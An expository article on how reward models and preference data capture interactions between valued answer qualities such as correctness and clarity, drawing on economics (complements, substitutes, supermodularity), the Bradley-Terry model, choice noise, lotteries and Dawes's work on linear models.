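# Complements and Substitutes in Reward Models: How Interactions Between Human Values Are Represented and Learned

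## What makes two values complements or substitutes?

Two things are complements when each is worth more in the presence of the other, and substitutes when each is worth less. The terms come from economics, where they describe goods. At the start of a 1974 essay, quoted in *Refuting Samuelson's Capitulation on the Re-switching of Techniques* (2019), the economist Paul Samuelson gave coffee and tea as an example of substitutes, because a person can drink one or the other, and tea and lemon as an example of complements, because the drinker wants them together.

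The qualities people want in writing can be complements or substitutes too. A clear explanation is worth more when it is also correct, while a second worked example usually helps a reader less than the first. These patterns matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models to produce answers that earn a high score, which stands in for human judgement. A scoring formula that gives each quality a fixed worth cannot express either pattern.

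### Attributes, utilities and rewards

An attribute is a property of an outcome that someone cares about and that can be present to varying degrees. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a paper on why automated scoring models prefer one answer to another, gives correctness, clarity and informativeness as typical attributes of a language model's answer. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. When several attributes matter, the function has to assign a number to every combination of them.

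In language model training, a reward model is a function, usually learned from human comparisons, that gives each answer to a prompt a number. A second model (the "policy") then learns to produce answers with high numbers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers typically build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text, removing the component that predicts the next word, and attaching a layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Reward models range in size from 350 million parameters to versions built on a 70-billion-parameter model. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback describes this scoring as compression, because helpfulness, honesty and much else end up in the same number.

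People do not usually supply that figure themselves. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Getting from picks to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of answers a and b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

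Under this formula, the log-odds of preferring *a* equal its reward minus the other answer's reward. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. People pick the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the formula the default objective for learning rewards from paired preferences.

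Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on differences in reward. A reward of 6 therefore means nothing by itself, since adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would leave the model's predicted choices unchanged. The same work recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful mainly because it yields a simple training objective.

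### The interaction between two attributes

Suppose that a person values answers to some question as follows. An answer that is neither correct nor clear is worth 0. A correct but unclear answer is worth 2, a clear but incorrect one is worth 1, and an answer with both attributes is worth 6. Taken separately, correctness and clarity contribute 2 and 1, which makes 3. Together they contribute 6. The interaction measures this discrepancy:

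interaction = value of both − value of the first alone − value of the second alone + value of neither.

Here it comes to 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = +3, which is positive, so correctness and clarity are complements for this person.

Clarity adds 1 to an incorrect answer and 4 to a correct answer, a difference of 3. Correctness adds 2 to an unclear answer and 5 to a clear answer, which is also a difference of 3. This difference is the interaction, and it is the same whichever attribute we start with. The interaction would also affect choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person would pick the clearer of two correct answers about 98% of the time, but the clearer of two incorrect answers only about 73% of the time.

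An answer might contain one worked example, another, both, or neither. It is worth 0 with neither, 2 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The interaction is 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1, so the examples are substitutes. The reader still prefers two examples to one, but the second adds only 1, when it would have added 2 on its own.

| Attributes | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
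|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and clarity | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | +3 |
| Two worked examples | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Correctness and clarity, simply added | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The last row shows an additive utility, meaning a sum of one term per attribute. Every interaction in an additive utility is zero.

The definition includes the "value of neither", even though it has no effect when it is 0, because a reward model has no natural zero. If all four values in the first row rise by 10, the calculation becomes 16 − 12 − 11 + 10, which is still +3. The interaction therefore doesn't depend on the additive constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined.

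*Ultra valuations* (Lehmann, 2017) defines the same quantity for items in a bundle, but measures the complementarity of two items *given* whatever else the person already has. Lehmann's standard example is left and right shoes, where the value of a collection is the number of complete pairs in it. For someone with no shoes, a left shoe and a right shoe are complements, because each is worthless without the other. If that person already has a spare left shoe, the interaction between another left shoe and a right shoe is zero, because the right shoe completes a pair either way. Two right shoes are now substitutes, because either one would complete the pair and the second would add nothing. Similarly, a claim that clarity and correctness are complements is incomplete unless it specifies what the rest of the answer is like.

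For attributes that come in degrees, a common way to write an interaction is as a product. Let c and l stand for correctness and clarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility

u = 2c + l + 3cl

reproduces all four values in the first row of the table, and the coefficient on the product, 3, is the interaction. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026), an economic paper on consumers who discover their tastes by trying things, uses this device for goods, with a separate coefficient for each pair. A positive coefficient marks complements and a negative one substitutes. The product form does assume that the interaction is equally strong along the whole scale. In other utility functions its size, or even its sign, can change between a poor answer and a good one.

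Researchers can easily miss an interaction if they vary only one attribute at a time. *RewardExplainer* describes earlier methods for explaining reward models as rewriting an answer to change one attribute, such as clarity, and observing how the model's preference shifts. With the values above, a researcher would find that clarity adds 4 when starting from correct answers, but only 1 when starting from incorrect ones. Both measurements would be correct, but the +3 interaction is the difference between them, so finding it requires both.

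### Compensation is a separate matter

Compensation means that more of one attribute can make up for less of another. It can occur with or without an interaction, so it is not enough to make two attributes substitutes.

A reward might score correctness and clarity from 0 to 10 and take a weighted sum, 2 × correctness + clarity. An answer with 8 for correctness and 4 for clarity earns 20, and so does an answer with 6 for correctness and 8 for clarity. Two points of clarity make up for one point of correctness everywhere on the scale, so a gain in one attribute can offset a loss in the other as long as there is room for the gain. Yet the two attributes don't interact, because one more point of clarity adds exactly 1 to the reward whether the answer is correct or incorrect.

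*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal single-number reward as approximately a weighted sum of an answer's scores on separate dimensions. With such a reward, good style can make up for factual errors at a fixed rate, a tradeoff that the person who chose the weights may never have intended.

Economic vocabulary is confusing here because economists call two goods "perfect substitutes" when a consumer will always trade one for the other at the same rate. Macmillan's *Using Indifference Curves*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a consumer who does not care whether her cookies are peanut butter or chocolate chip, so any ten cookies are as good as any other ten. Her indifference curves, which join the combinations she likes equally well, are straight lines. But if her utility is simply the number of cookies, the interaction between the two flavours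 is zero. Similarly, correctness and clarity in a weighted sum are perfect substitutes in the textbook sense, but they are neither substitutes nor complements when those terms are defined by interaction.

An early example of the textbook usage is Hicks and Allen's *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), which based its account of demand on the amount of one good that would "just compensate" a person for losing a little of another. Perfect substitutes, with straight indifference lines, were at one extreme, and goods that a person must use in fixed proportions were at the other. Later economists described the cases in between with a family of constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formulas. This scale measures how easily one good can compensate for the loss of another, not whether their interaction is negative or positive.

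Complements can also compensate for each other. Under the earlier utility 2c + l + 3cl, a fully correct answer with a clarity of 0.25 is worth 3, and so is a half-correct answer with a clarity of 0.8. The greater clarity makes up for the lost correctness, but only up to a point, because a perfectly clear answer with no correctness is worth only 1. A stricter rule would set the reward equal to the lower of the two scores. Correctness and clarity are complements under that rule too, but once correctness is the lower score, extra clarity can't make up for a further loss of it.

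### Two definitions from economics

The interaction is a version of a definition that economists associate with Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto, writing around the turn of the twentieth century. Two goods are complements if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, meaning the extra satisfaction from a little more of it. The definition is based directly on the utility function and applies even when there are only two goods.

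Hicks and Allen rejected it because choices reveal a ranking, and a ranking alone does not determine the sign of an interaction. They used demand to define the terms instead. Suppose the price of tea falls, and the drinker's income falls just enough to leave her as well off as before. She will buy more tea. If she now buys less coffee, coffee competes with tea. If she buys more lemon too, and less of something else, lemon complements tea. The definition needs this third good because a person who gets more of one good and ends up equally well off must give up some of another. With only two goods, they would always be substitutes.

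Economists have since refined the demand-based approach, but it still has problems. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) separates "gross" complements, which depend on how purchases respond to a price, from "net" complements, which depend on that response after income is adjusted for the price change. The net version is symmetric, but in the gross version lemon can be a complement of tea while tea is not a complement of lemon. Even the net version has an odd feature, which Weinstein illustrates in *Direct Complementarity* with an investor who holds three assets. Assets 1 and 2 are substitutes, but they may become complements if a mutual fund that mixes all three replaces asset 3, even though the investor can still buy the same portfolios at the same prices.

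The two approaches can also give the same goods opposite labels. *Quasi-linear preferences with Auspitz-Lieben-Pareto* cites a result by the economist Christian Weber about strongly concave utility functions, under which each further unit of a good adds less utility than the last. If all goods are complements by the utility-based test under such a function, they are all substitutes by the demand-based test with the adjustment to income.

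The utility-based definition is the more useful of the two for reward models. Values such as clarity have no prices to vary and no demand to observe, but we can compute their interactions from a reward model's outputs. The old objection to this definition also has less force here. In *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, Chambers and Echenique (2006) criticise the definition severely (a supermodular function is one with no negative interactions), but they accept it in settings where the size of the numbers matters and not only their order. Rewards fit that description fairly well. If the Bradley-Terry model's assumption holds, the size of the gap between two rewards determines how often people choose the better answer. The size of rewards also affects a policy that maximises their average.

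### Other uses of the same words

Researchers also use "complements" and "substitutes" for relations between things other than attributes. The most established such usage concerns rival options. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, treat two options as substitutes when raising the utility of one lowers the probability that people choose the other. In the popular logit model, the probability of choosing an option is e raised to its utility, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

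Answers can compete for votes even when the values they are judged on are complements. If two equally good answers each get half the votes and a near-copy of the second, of the same quality, is added, the logit formula gives each of the three a third. The second answer loses votes even though nothing about it has changed. (The formula takes as many votes from the first answer, which is questionable, since people who liked that answer have little reason to switch.) Feng and colleagues prove that random utility models, the broad class in which a person picks the option with the highest utility after some random noise, allow only substitutability between options. This result doesn't restrict how attributes interact. Options compete because the chooser takes only one, but a single answer can be both correct and clear, so a reward can have a large positive interaction between correctness and clarity.

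Attributes can also occur together in data without interacting. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which uses "complementary" to describe two training methods that support each other, assumes in its theory that better answers tend to score higher on helpfulness, correctness and coherence at the same time. This is plausible, but it describes which answers exist, not what people value in them. Suppose that of 100 answers, 45 are both correct and clear, 45 are neither, and 10 have only one of the two attributes. Correctness and clarity are then closely correlated, but the interaction is still zero for a reader who simply adds their values. If there were instead 25 answers of each type, the attributes would be uncorrelated, but the interaction would still be +3 for a reader who assigns 0 to answers with neither attribute, 2 and 1 to answers with just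 one, and 6 to answers with both.

The association between an attribute and people's ratings also needs careful interpretation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in answer length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. People may like length, or they may like something that long answers tend to contain. In either case, we can't tell whether length is worth more in a correct answer than in an incorrect one. The same ambiguity arises in reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that Bradley-Terry training records which answer won but not which dimension decided the result, and that the resulting models tend to pick up surface correlations.

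Finally, training objectives can help or hinder each other. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe that objectives often conflict when developers train one model for several of them. Their system gives each objective its own output layer on top of a shared network. In experiments on mathematics, human values and tutoring, they report gains on several objectives at once with limited interference. This interference depends on the network and the training method. A student might value accuracy and engagement in a tutor as strong complements even if training for engagement makes a particular model less accurate. A better training method could remove that conflict without changing how the student values the two.

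## Can comparisons show whether two values interact?

Comparisons can reveal an interaction, but usually only if they show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If we know only how someone ranks the possible answers, complements and substitutes tend to look the same. We can tell them apart by how often people pick each answer when their choices are noisy, or by which gambles over answers they prefer. Both methods depend on assumptions that can fail, and they can give conflicting results.

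### What a ranking leaves open

Let x and y be positive scores for correctness and clarity. The utilities xy, log x + log y and −1/(xy) all rank answers in the same order because each increases with the product xy. But their cross-derivatives differ. The cross-derivative is the rate at which the marginal utility of one attribute changes as the other increases, so it measures the interaction when attributes vary smoothly.

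| Utility | Cross-derivative | Both scores 1 | One score 2, the other 1 | Both scores 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| log x + log y | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |
| −1/(xy) | −1/(x²y²) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A person who always picks the answer with the higher utility would make the same choices under all three, so we couldn't tell from her choices whether she sees correctness and clarity as complements, substitutes or neither.

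This was Hicks and Allen's objection to the utility-based definition. Chambers and Echenique consider it incomplete because it shows only that rescaling the utility can change the sign at one point, while a ranking of many outcomes might still rule out complementarity as a whole. They prove that this rarely happens. If a person strictly prefers more of every attribute and there are finitely many outcomes, some supermodular utility represents her ranking. The theorem applies to any finite lattice, which is a set where every two outcomes have a join (the smallest outcome with at least as much of everything as either) and a meet (the largest outcome with no more of anything than either). All the combinations of a list of attributes form a lattice.

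The strictly increasing case has a short proof. Let u be the person's utility, and let d be the smallest increase in u between any outcome and another that has more of something and no less of anything else. Take two outcomes x and y, each of which has more of something than the other. The utility of their join is at least d higher than the utility of either. Now replace u with exp(ku), where k is at least (ln 2)/d. The join's value is then at least twice the larger of the values of x and y, so it is at least their sum. The meet's value is also positive, so the interaction is positive.

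For −exp(−ku), the same reasoning applies to the meet. All the utilities are negative, and the meet is at least twice as bad as the worse of x and y, so the interaction is negative. Both replacements are increasing functions of u, so they preserve the ranking, but this one makes the utility submodular and the other makes it supermodular.

Applying these transformations to the earlier examples reverses the sign of each interaction without changing any ranking. The smallest rise in utility there is 1 and k can be ln 2, so exp(ku) is 2 to the power u. The utilities for correctness and clarity were 0, 2, 1 and 6, with an interaction of +3. Under −exp(−ku) they become −1, −0.25, −0.5 and about −0.02, and the interaction is −0.27. The two worked examples had utilities of 0, 2, 2 and 3 and an interaction of −1. Under exp(ku) these become 1, 4, 4 and 8, and the interaction is +1.

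*Infinite Supermodularity and Preferences* (Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang) extends the theorem to a much stronger property. A supermodular utility has no negative interactions between pairs of attributes, but it can still have them among three or more. An infinitely supermodular utility has no negative interactions among any number of attributes. The paper proves that such a utility can also represent any complete ranking in which more is always strictly better. The proof works up from the worst outcome, assigning each combination of attributes a bonus of zero or more, and values an outcome at the sum of the bonuses for every combination it contains. For the two worked examples, a bonus of 2 for each and a further 1 for having both gives 0 for neither, 2 for either one alone and 5 for both, which is the same ranking as before. Even if a person values each extra example less than the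 last, bonuses like these can reproduce her ranking as long as she always strictly prefers more.

We can't tell from purchases whether two values interact, either. Chambers and Echenique show that if some utility function can explain what a consumer buys under different budgets, a supermodular one can too.

### What a ranking can rule out

The theorem requires that more of each value is always strictly better. When this fails, a ranking can reveal the sign of the interaction. Suppose a reader finds an answer with either of two worked examples better than an answer with neither, and just as good as an answer with both. The interaction then equals the value of an answer with neither example minus the value of an answer with one, which is negative on any scale. The interaction must also be negative if clarity improves incorrect answers but makes correct ones worse, perhaps because an expert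 reader finds the extra explanation tedious.

The general condition is quasisupermodularity, introduced by the economists Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon. If an improvement strictly helps a poorer outcome, it must also strictly help a richer one, and if it does no harm to the poorer outcome, it must do no harm to the richer one. Chambers and Echenique show that a ranking where more is never worse has a supermodular representation exactly when it meets this condition. Any increasing change of scale preserves the condition, but Yu (2024) uses a four-outcome example in *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* to show that the sum of two utilities that satisfy it may not.

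We can also learn more from rankings if we assume diminishing returns. Suppose a reader refuses to give up one point of clarity for half a point more correctness when correctness starts at 1, but accepts when it starts at 1.5. If correctness has diminishing returns, the half point is worth no more to her the second time. If correctness and clarity are complements, the lost point of clarity matters to her at least as much. The trade should therefore be no more attractive the second time, so at least one of the two assumptions is wrong. This is a version of an example that Chambers and Echenique use to show that supermodularity and concavity can be refuted jointly, even though neither can be refuted alone from consumption data.

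More usefully for reward models, a ranking can refute additivity. If the attributes are all yes-or-no and desirable, this takes at least three of them, because with two we can always choose positive weights that give the right order. Suppose that a reader prefers brevity to detailed working when an answer is incorrect, but the reverse when it is correct. In an additive utility, correctness adds the same amount to both options, so it cancels out of the comparison. The first preference then requires a larger term for brevity than for detailed working, and the second requires the opposite, so no additive utility fits both.

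This also tells us something about the interactions themselves. Subtracting the interaction between correctness and brevity from the interaction between correctness and detailed working leaves

[u(correct, detailed) − u(correct, brief)] + [u(incorrect, brief) − u(incorrect, detailed)],

and both brackets are positive. Detailed working must therefore have the higher interaction with correctness, on any scale that respects the ranking. But the ranking does not say where zero is. The two interactions could be +2 and +1, or +1 and −1, or −1 and −2.

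If there is no such reversal, we can't conclude that the utility is additive. An interaction may be too weak to change the order of any two answers, or, as with xy, a change of scale may remove it.

### How noisy choices reveal the sign

People don't always choose the same way, and this inconsistency contains information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Suppose that answers with both attributes beat answers that are only correct 90% of the time, while answers that are only clear beat answers with neither attribute 70% of the time. Both comparisons measure what clarity adds, first to a correct answer and then to an incorrect one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the differences in reward are the log-odds:

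- clarity in a correct answer: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20
- clarity in an incorrect answer: ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85
- interaction: 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35

Correctness and clarity are complements. A ranking would have recorded only that clarity won both times.

This calculation uses a particular link function, the rule that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. Other links give different numbers, but if the same increasing link applies to both comparisons, a 90% probability reflects a larger difference in reward than a 70% probability. The sign is therefore the same for any such link.

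| Link | Clarity in a correct answer | Clarity in an incorrect answer | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (probability = 0.5 + difference) | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 2.0 |
| Normal noise (probit) | 1.28 | 0.52 | +0.76 | 2.4 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 2.20 | 0.85 | +1.35 | 2.6 |
| Heavy-tailed noise (Cauchy) | 3.08 | 0.73 | +2.35 | 4.2 |

The interactions are in different units, so it is fairer to compare the ratio of clarity's value in a correct answer to its value in an incorrect one. This ratio is between 2 and 4.2, depending on the link.

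The sign is this secure only when we compare the same improvement in two settings. With other comparisons, it can depend on the link. Suppose every comparison is against an answer with neither attribute, and that correctness alone wins 80% of the time, clarity alone 80%, and both together 95%. The interaction is the reward difference for both together minus the differences for each alone. The logistic link gives 2.94 − 1.39 − 1.39, or about +0.17, while the normal link gives 1.64 − 0.84 − 0.84, or about −0.04.

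Richer data can help to determine the link. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies training when the link is completely unknown but shared by all comparisons. It shows that with three or more possible answers and enough variety in the comparisons, the data still determine the reward up to a shift and a change of unit. This works because differences in reward are additive. If answer A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time, then A should beat C 90% of the time under the logistic link, 91% under the normal link and 100% under the linear link. The observed rate at which A beats C can therefore distinguish these links, though telling 90% from 91% takes a lot of data.

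*Sign-SZPO* (2025), which presents a training method for unknown links, is more pessimistic and calls recovering rewards "difficult, if not impossible". The method therefore estimates only which option has the higher reward. That may be enough to improve a policy step by step, but it discards the difference between 90% and 70%, which we need to detect an interaction.

### When choice frequencies mislead

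The 90% and 70% figures show an interaction only if a given difference in reward makes choices equally predictable in both comparisons. This condition can fail in several ways.

If people nearly always agree, their choices contain too little noise to measure the interaction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choice rates of 99.9% and 99% would imply an interaction of 2.31. But if we collected 50 labels for each comparison, the better answer would more likely than not win all 50 in both comparisons. The likelihood then keeps rising as the estimated difference in reward grows, so there is no finite best estimate. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, the model's estimates for a fixed set of items are determined (up to a constant) only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from every item to every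 other. No such chain can lead to an answer that never loses. The difference in reward that a reward model learns then depends on details of training, such as when training stops.

Even exact choice frequencies can hide how much two improvements differ in importance when both frequencies are near 100%. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. People would choose the better version nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. They also point out that most preference datasets contain just one label for each pair of answers. One label can't show a 90% choice rate, so a reward model has to estimate the rate from other pairs that it treats as similar.

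Noise can also differ between pairs. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the true difference in reward multiplied by the evaluator's attention. If attention is constant and there is no default tendency, attention only changes the unit of reward. If attention varies, it can make two values appear to interact when they don't. Suppose that clarity adds 1 to the reward of every answer, but readers notice it more easily in correct answers (attention 2.20) than in incorrect ones (attention 0.85), where errors distract them. They will choose the clearer answer 90% of the time when both answers are correct and 70% of the time when both are incorrect, and we will wrongly infer an interaction of 1.35.

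We can check for some of these problems by measuring the same interaction with comparisons that add correctness instead of clarity. If answers that are only correct beat answers with neither attribute 80% of the time, then answers with both attributes should beat answers that are only clear 94% of the time. Otherwise, no reward fits all four comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. This follows from Xing's general condition that the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Xing finds violations too large to be sampling noise in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare pairs of language models.

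Passing this test doesn't prove that the interaction is real. Attention could vary in a way that satisfies the cycle condition, and Xing proves that ordinary comparisons can't in general separate reward, attention and default tendencies. More labels of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, but evidence from outside the labels might. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgements, he finds that response times carry information that single choices lack about the size of the difference.

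When the test fails, Bradley-Terry training still produces a reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it converges to the closest fit to the observed choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. If comparisons about clarity imply an interaction of 1.35 and comparisons about correctness imply 0.35, the fitted value will fall between the two, and how close it is to each depends on how many of each kind of comparison the developer collected.

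A perfect fit can also hide how people value two qualities together. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing answers come independently from a "good" and a "bad" source, as they may in synthetic data. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of how much more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad source. Suppose the good source makes 80% of its answers correct and 80% clear, independently, and the bad source makes 40% correct and 40% clear, also independently. Correctness and clarity each add 1.79 to the reward, and their interaction is zero. It would still be zero if every reader considered them strong complements, because the labels record only which source wrote each answer, not what readers value.

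Finally, pooling annotators who disagree can give the estimated interaction the opposite sign from their average interaction. Suppose that all annotators value detailed working at 1 in an incorrect answer, where it helps them find the mistake. In a correct answer, half of them value it at 5 and the other half at −1. The interactions are +4 and −2, which average to +1. But a choice rate can't exceed 100%, so the pooled rate understates how strongly the first half prefers detailed working. In the pooled data, detailed working wins 73% of the time in incorrect answers and only 63% in correct ones, which implies an interaction of −0.46. Using different annotators for each comparison could make the error larger.

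*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, describes Qin and colleagues' result that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mixture of preferences in such a group. Rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Knowing which annotator gave which label would also help in this example, because we could then estimate each group's interaction separately.

### Choices between lotteries

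The other way to find the sign of the interaction is to ask about gambles, such as a choice between two language models. Half of the first model's answers are both correct and clear, and the other half are neither. Half of the second model's answers are correct but unclear, and the other half are clear but incorrect. Each model is correct half the time and clear half the time, so they differ only in whether the two attributes occur in the same answers.

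A person who maximises expected utility values the first model at ½[u(both) + u(neither)] and the second at ½[u(correct only) + u(clear only)]. The difference is half the interaction, so she will choose the first model if the attributes are complements and the second if they are substitutes. With the earlier values for correctness and clarity, the first model is worth 3 and the second 1.5, so she chooses the first. For the two worked examples, the models are worth 1.5 and 2, so she chooses the second.

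Meyer and Strulovici (2013), in *The Supermodular Stochastic Ordering*, give the general form of this test. Their basic step shifts probability from outcomes where one attribute is high and the other low to outcomes where both are high or both are low, without changing how often each attribute takes each value. Such a shift doesn't change the expected value of an additive utility function. They prove that one distribution gives at least as much expected utility as another under every supermodular utility function exactly when a series of these steps turns the second into the first. With more than two attributes, each step changes two and holds the rest fixed, so a test on one pair shows how the two interact at those fixed values.

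Lotteries matter for training because a policy is itself a lottery over answers, and training maximises its average reward. A ranking of answers would be enough if a policy could give the best possible answer to every prompt, but real policies have limited abilities and often have to give worse answers to some prompts in order to give better answers to others. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe action is better if it is 9. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases, because winning beats safety and safety beats losing. Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result for language models, that no algorithm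 given only which answer won can always select the best available model.

The sign of the interaction affects these averages. Suppose a developer can make only half of a model's answers correct and half of them clear. The average reward is highest when the correct answers are also the clear ones if the two values are complements, and when the clear answers are the other half if they are substitutes. Chambers and Echenique describe the same structure in Gary Becker's 1973 model of marriage, where pairing the tallest men with the tallest women maximises the total surplus if the surplus is supermodular in height. An increasing change of scale can overturn the conclusion in both cases, so a developer who rescales a reward this way before training may change which answers the policy learns to favour.

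Choice frequencies and choices between gambles can give interactions of opposite sign for the same person. Suppose that someone's choices between single answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 0, 2, 1 and 6, which implies an interaction of +3. But when she chooses between gambles, she dislikes risk and maximises the average of −exp(−kr), where r is the reward and k is ln 2. The first model then has a value of −0.51 and the second −0.38. She chooses the second, whose answers always have exactly one attribute, which implies that correctness and clarity are substitutes. Her choices are consistent, because choice frequencies measure how reliably she can tell that one answer is better, while gambles measure how much risk of a worse answer she will accept for a chance of a better one.

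A policy trained on the rewards inferred from her choice frequencies would prefer the first model, the one she rejects. If she is the only user and she cares about reliability, her choices between gambles are the better guide. It's less clear which to use when the average is over thousands of people who each see one answer, since none of them experiences the whole lottery.

Money is another scale for measuring preferences. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. If someone would pay $4 for clarity in a correct answer and $1 in an incorrect one, the interaction is $3, and it doesn't have to be inferred from noise in people's choices. The distribution of amounts was more peaked and had thinner tails than the logistic distribution that Whitfill and Slocum expect under Bradley-Terry.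 A model trained on the amounts also predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. This is some evidence that choice frequencies are a poor measure of how much people value an improvement, although the payments were hypothetical and the test favoured the model trained on the same kind of label.

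## Do people's judgements show such interactions?

Some human values clearly interact, but it is hard to tell from people's judgements how often or how strongly. A weighted sum usually predicts judgements well even when people reach them in a quite different way, so a good additive fit is weak evidence that someone's values are additive. Judgements can also depart from a weighted sum even if the person's values don't interact.

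### Why weighted sums predict so well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for additive models in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He calls a weighted sum "improper" if its weights were not chosen to give the best fit, for example if they are all equal. In one test, he took 111 graduate students and used their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous institution to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate them. An equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, though he could compare them for only 23 of the students.

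An experiment that Yntema and Torgerson published in 1961 bears more directly on interactions. It assigned each ellipse in a set a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, so each attribute affects the value only through its interactions with the others. Participants estimated each ellipse's value and then saw the correct one. According to Dawes, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values, while an equally weighted sum of the three attributes had a correlation of 0.97.

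A little algebra explains how a sum can do so well. Suppose that each attribute varies independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and write a, b and c for the distances of i, j and k from their average of ½. Then

ij + jk + ik = ¾ + (a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ac).

The first bracket is a plain sum. The second contains the interactions, but each distance is at most ½, so each product is at most ¼ and usually much less. The plain sum accounts for 12/13 of the variance, which gives a correlation of 0.96.

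The earlier example of correctness and clarity behaves in much the same way. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, the best additive fit is:

| Answer | Value | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correct nor clear | 0 | −0.75 |
| Clear only | 1 | 1.75 |
| Correct only | 2 | 2.75 |
| Both | 6 | 5.25 |

The fit has a correlation of 0.94 with the true values and ranks all four answers correctly. But it assigns clarity a value of 2.5 in every answer, when clarity is worth 1 in an incorrect answer and 4 in a correct one. The interaction accounts for only 11% of the variance, so someone who only wanted to predict judgements could reasonably leave it out. However, good prediction does not guarantee good results when a policy optimises the prediction.

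Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gives the general condition for this to work, which is that each attribute must push the judgement in the same direction whatever the other attributes are. He and Len Rorer ran computer simulations of various nonlinear rules that met this condition and found that weighted sums came close to all of them. A sum would do worse for the expert reader mentioned earlier, who finds extra clarity tedious in correct answers.

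Measurement error also makes judgements look more additive than they are. Dawes and Mark Gold considered a rule that accepts a case only if both of its scores exceed a cutoff. With perfect measurement, the boundary between acceptance and rejection has a right-angled corner, which no weighted sum can match. As the scores become noisier, the best boundary becomes more rounded and approaches a straight line, which is what a weighted sum produces. In the example above, suppose that labels for correctness and clarity are each right only 80% of the time. The estimated average effect of correctness then falls from 3.5 to 2.1, but the estimated interaction falls proportionally more, from 3 to about 1.1, because errors in both labels dilute it.

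The exact weights also matter little, as long as their signs stay the same. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several prediction problems, fixing only the signs. On average, these predicted outcomes about as well as weights fitted to the judges' own decisions. So a good fit doesn't show that judges add up the factors, let alone that they use particular weights. Dawes borrows the word "paramorphic" for models that reproduce a judge's answers without describing how the judge reached them.

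### Rules that do not add

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people often choose by elimination. *Elimination by aspects*, an online entry on behavioural economics, gives the example of a traveller who first rejects every hotel with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach, then by guest reviews, until one hotel remains. Her rule is non-compensatory, because she rejects a two-star hotel however close it is to the beach.

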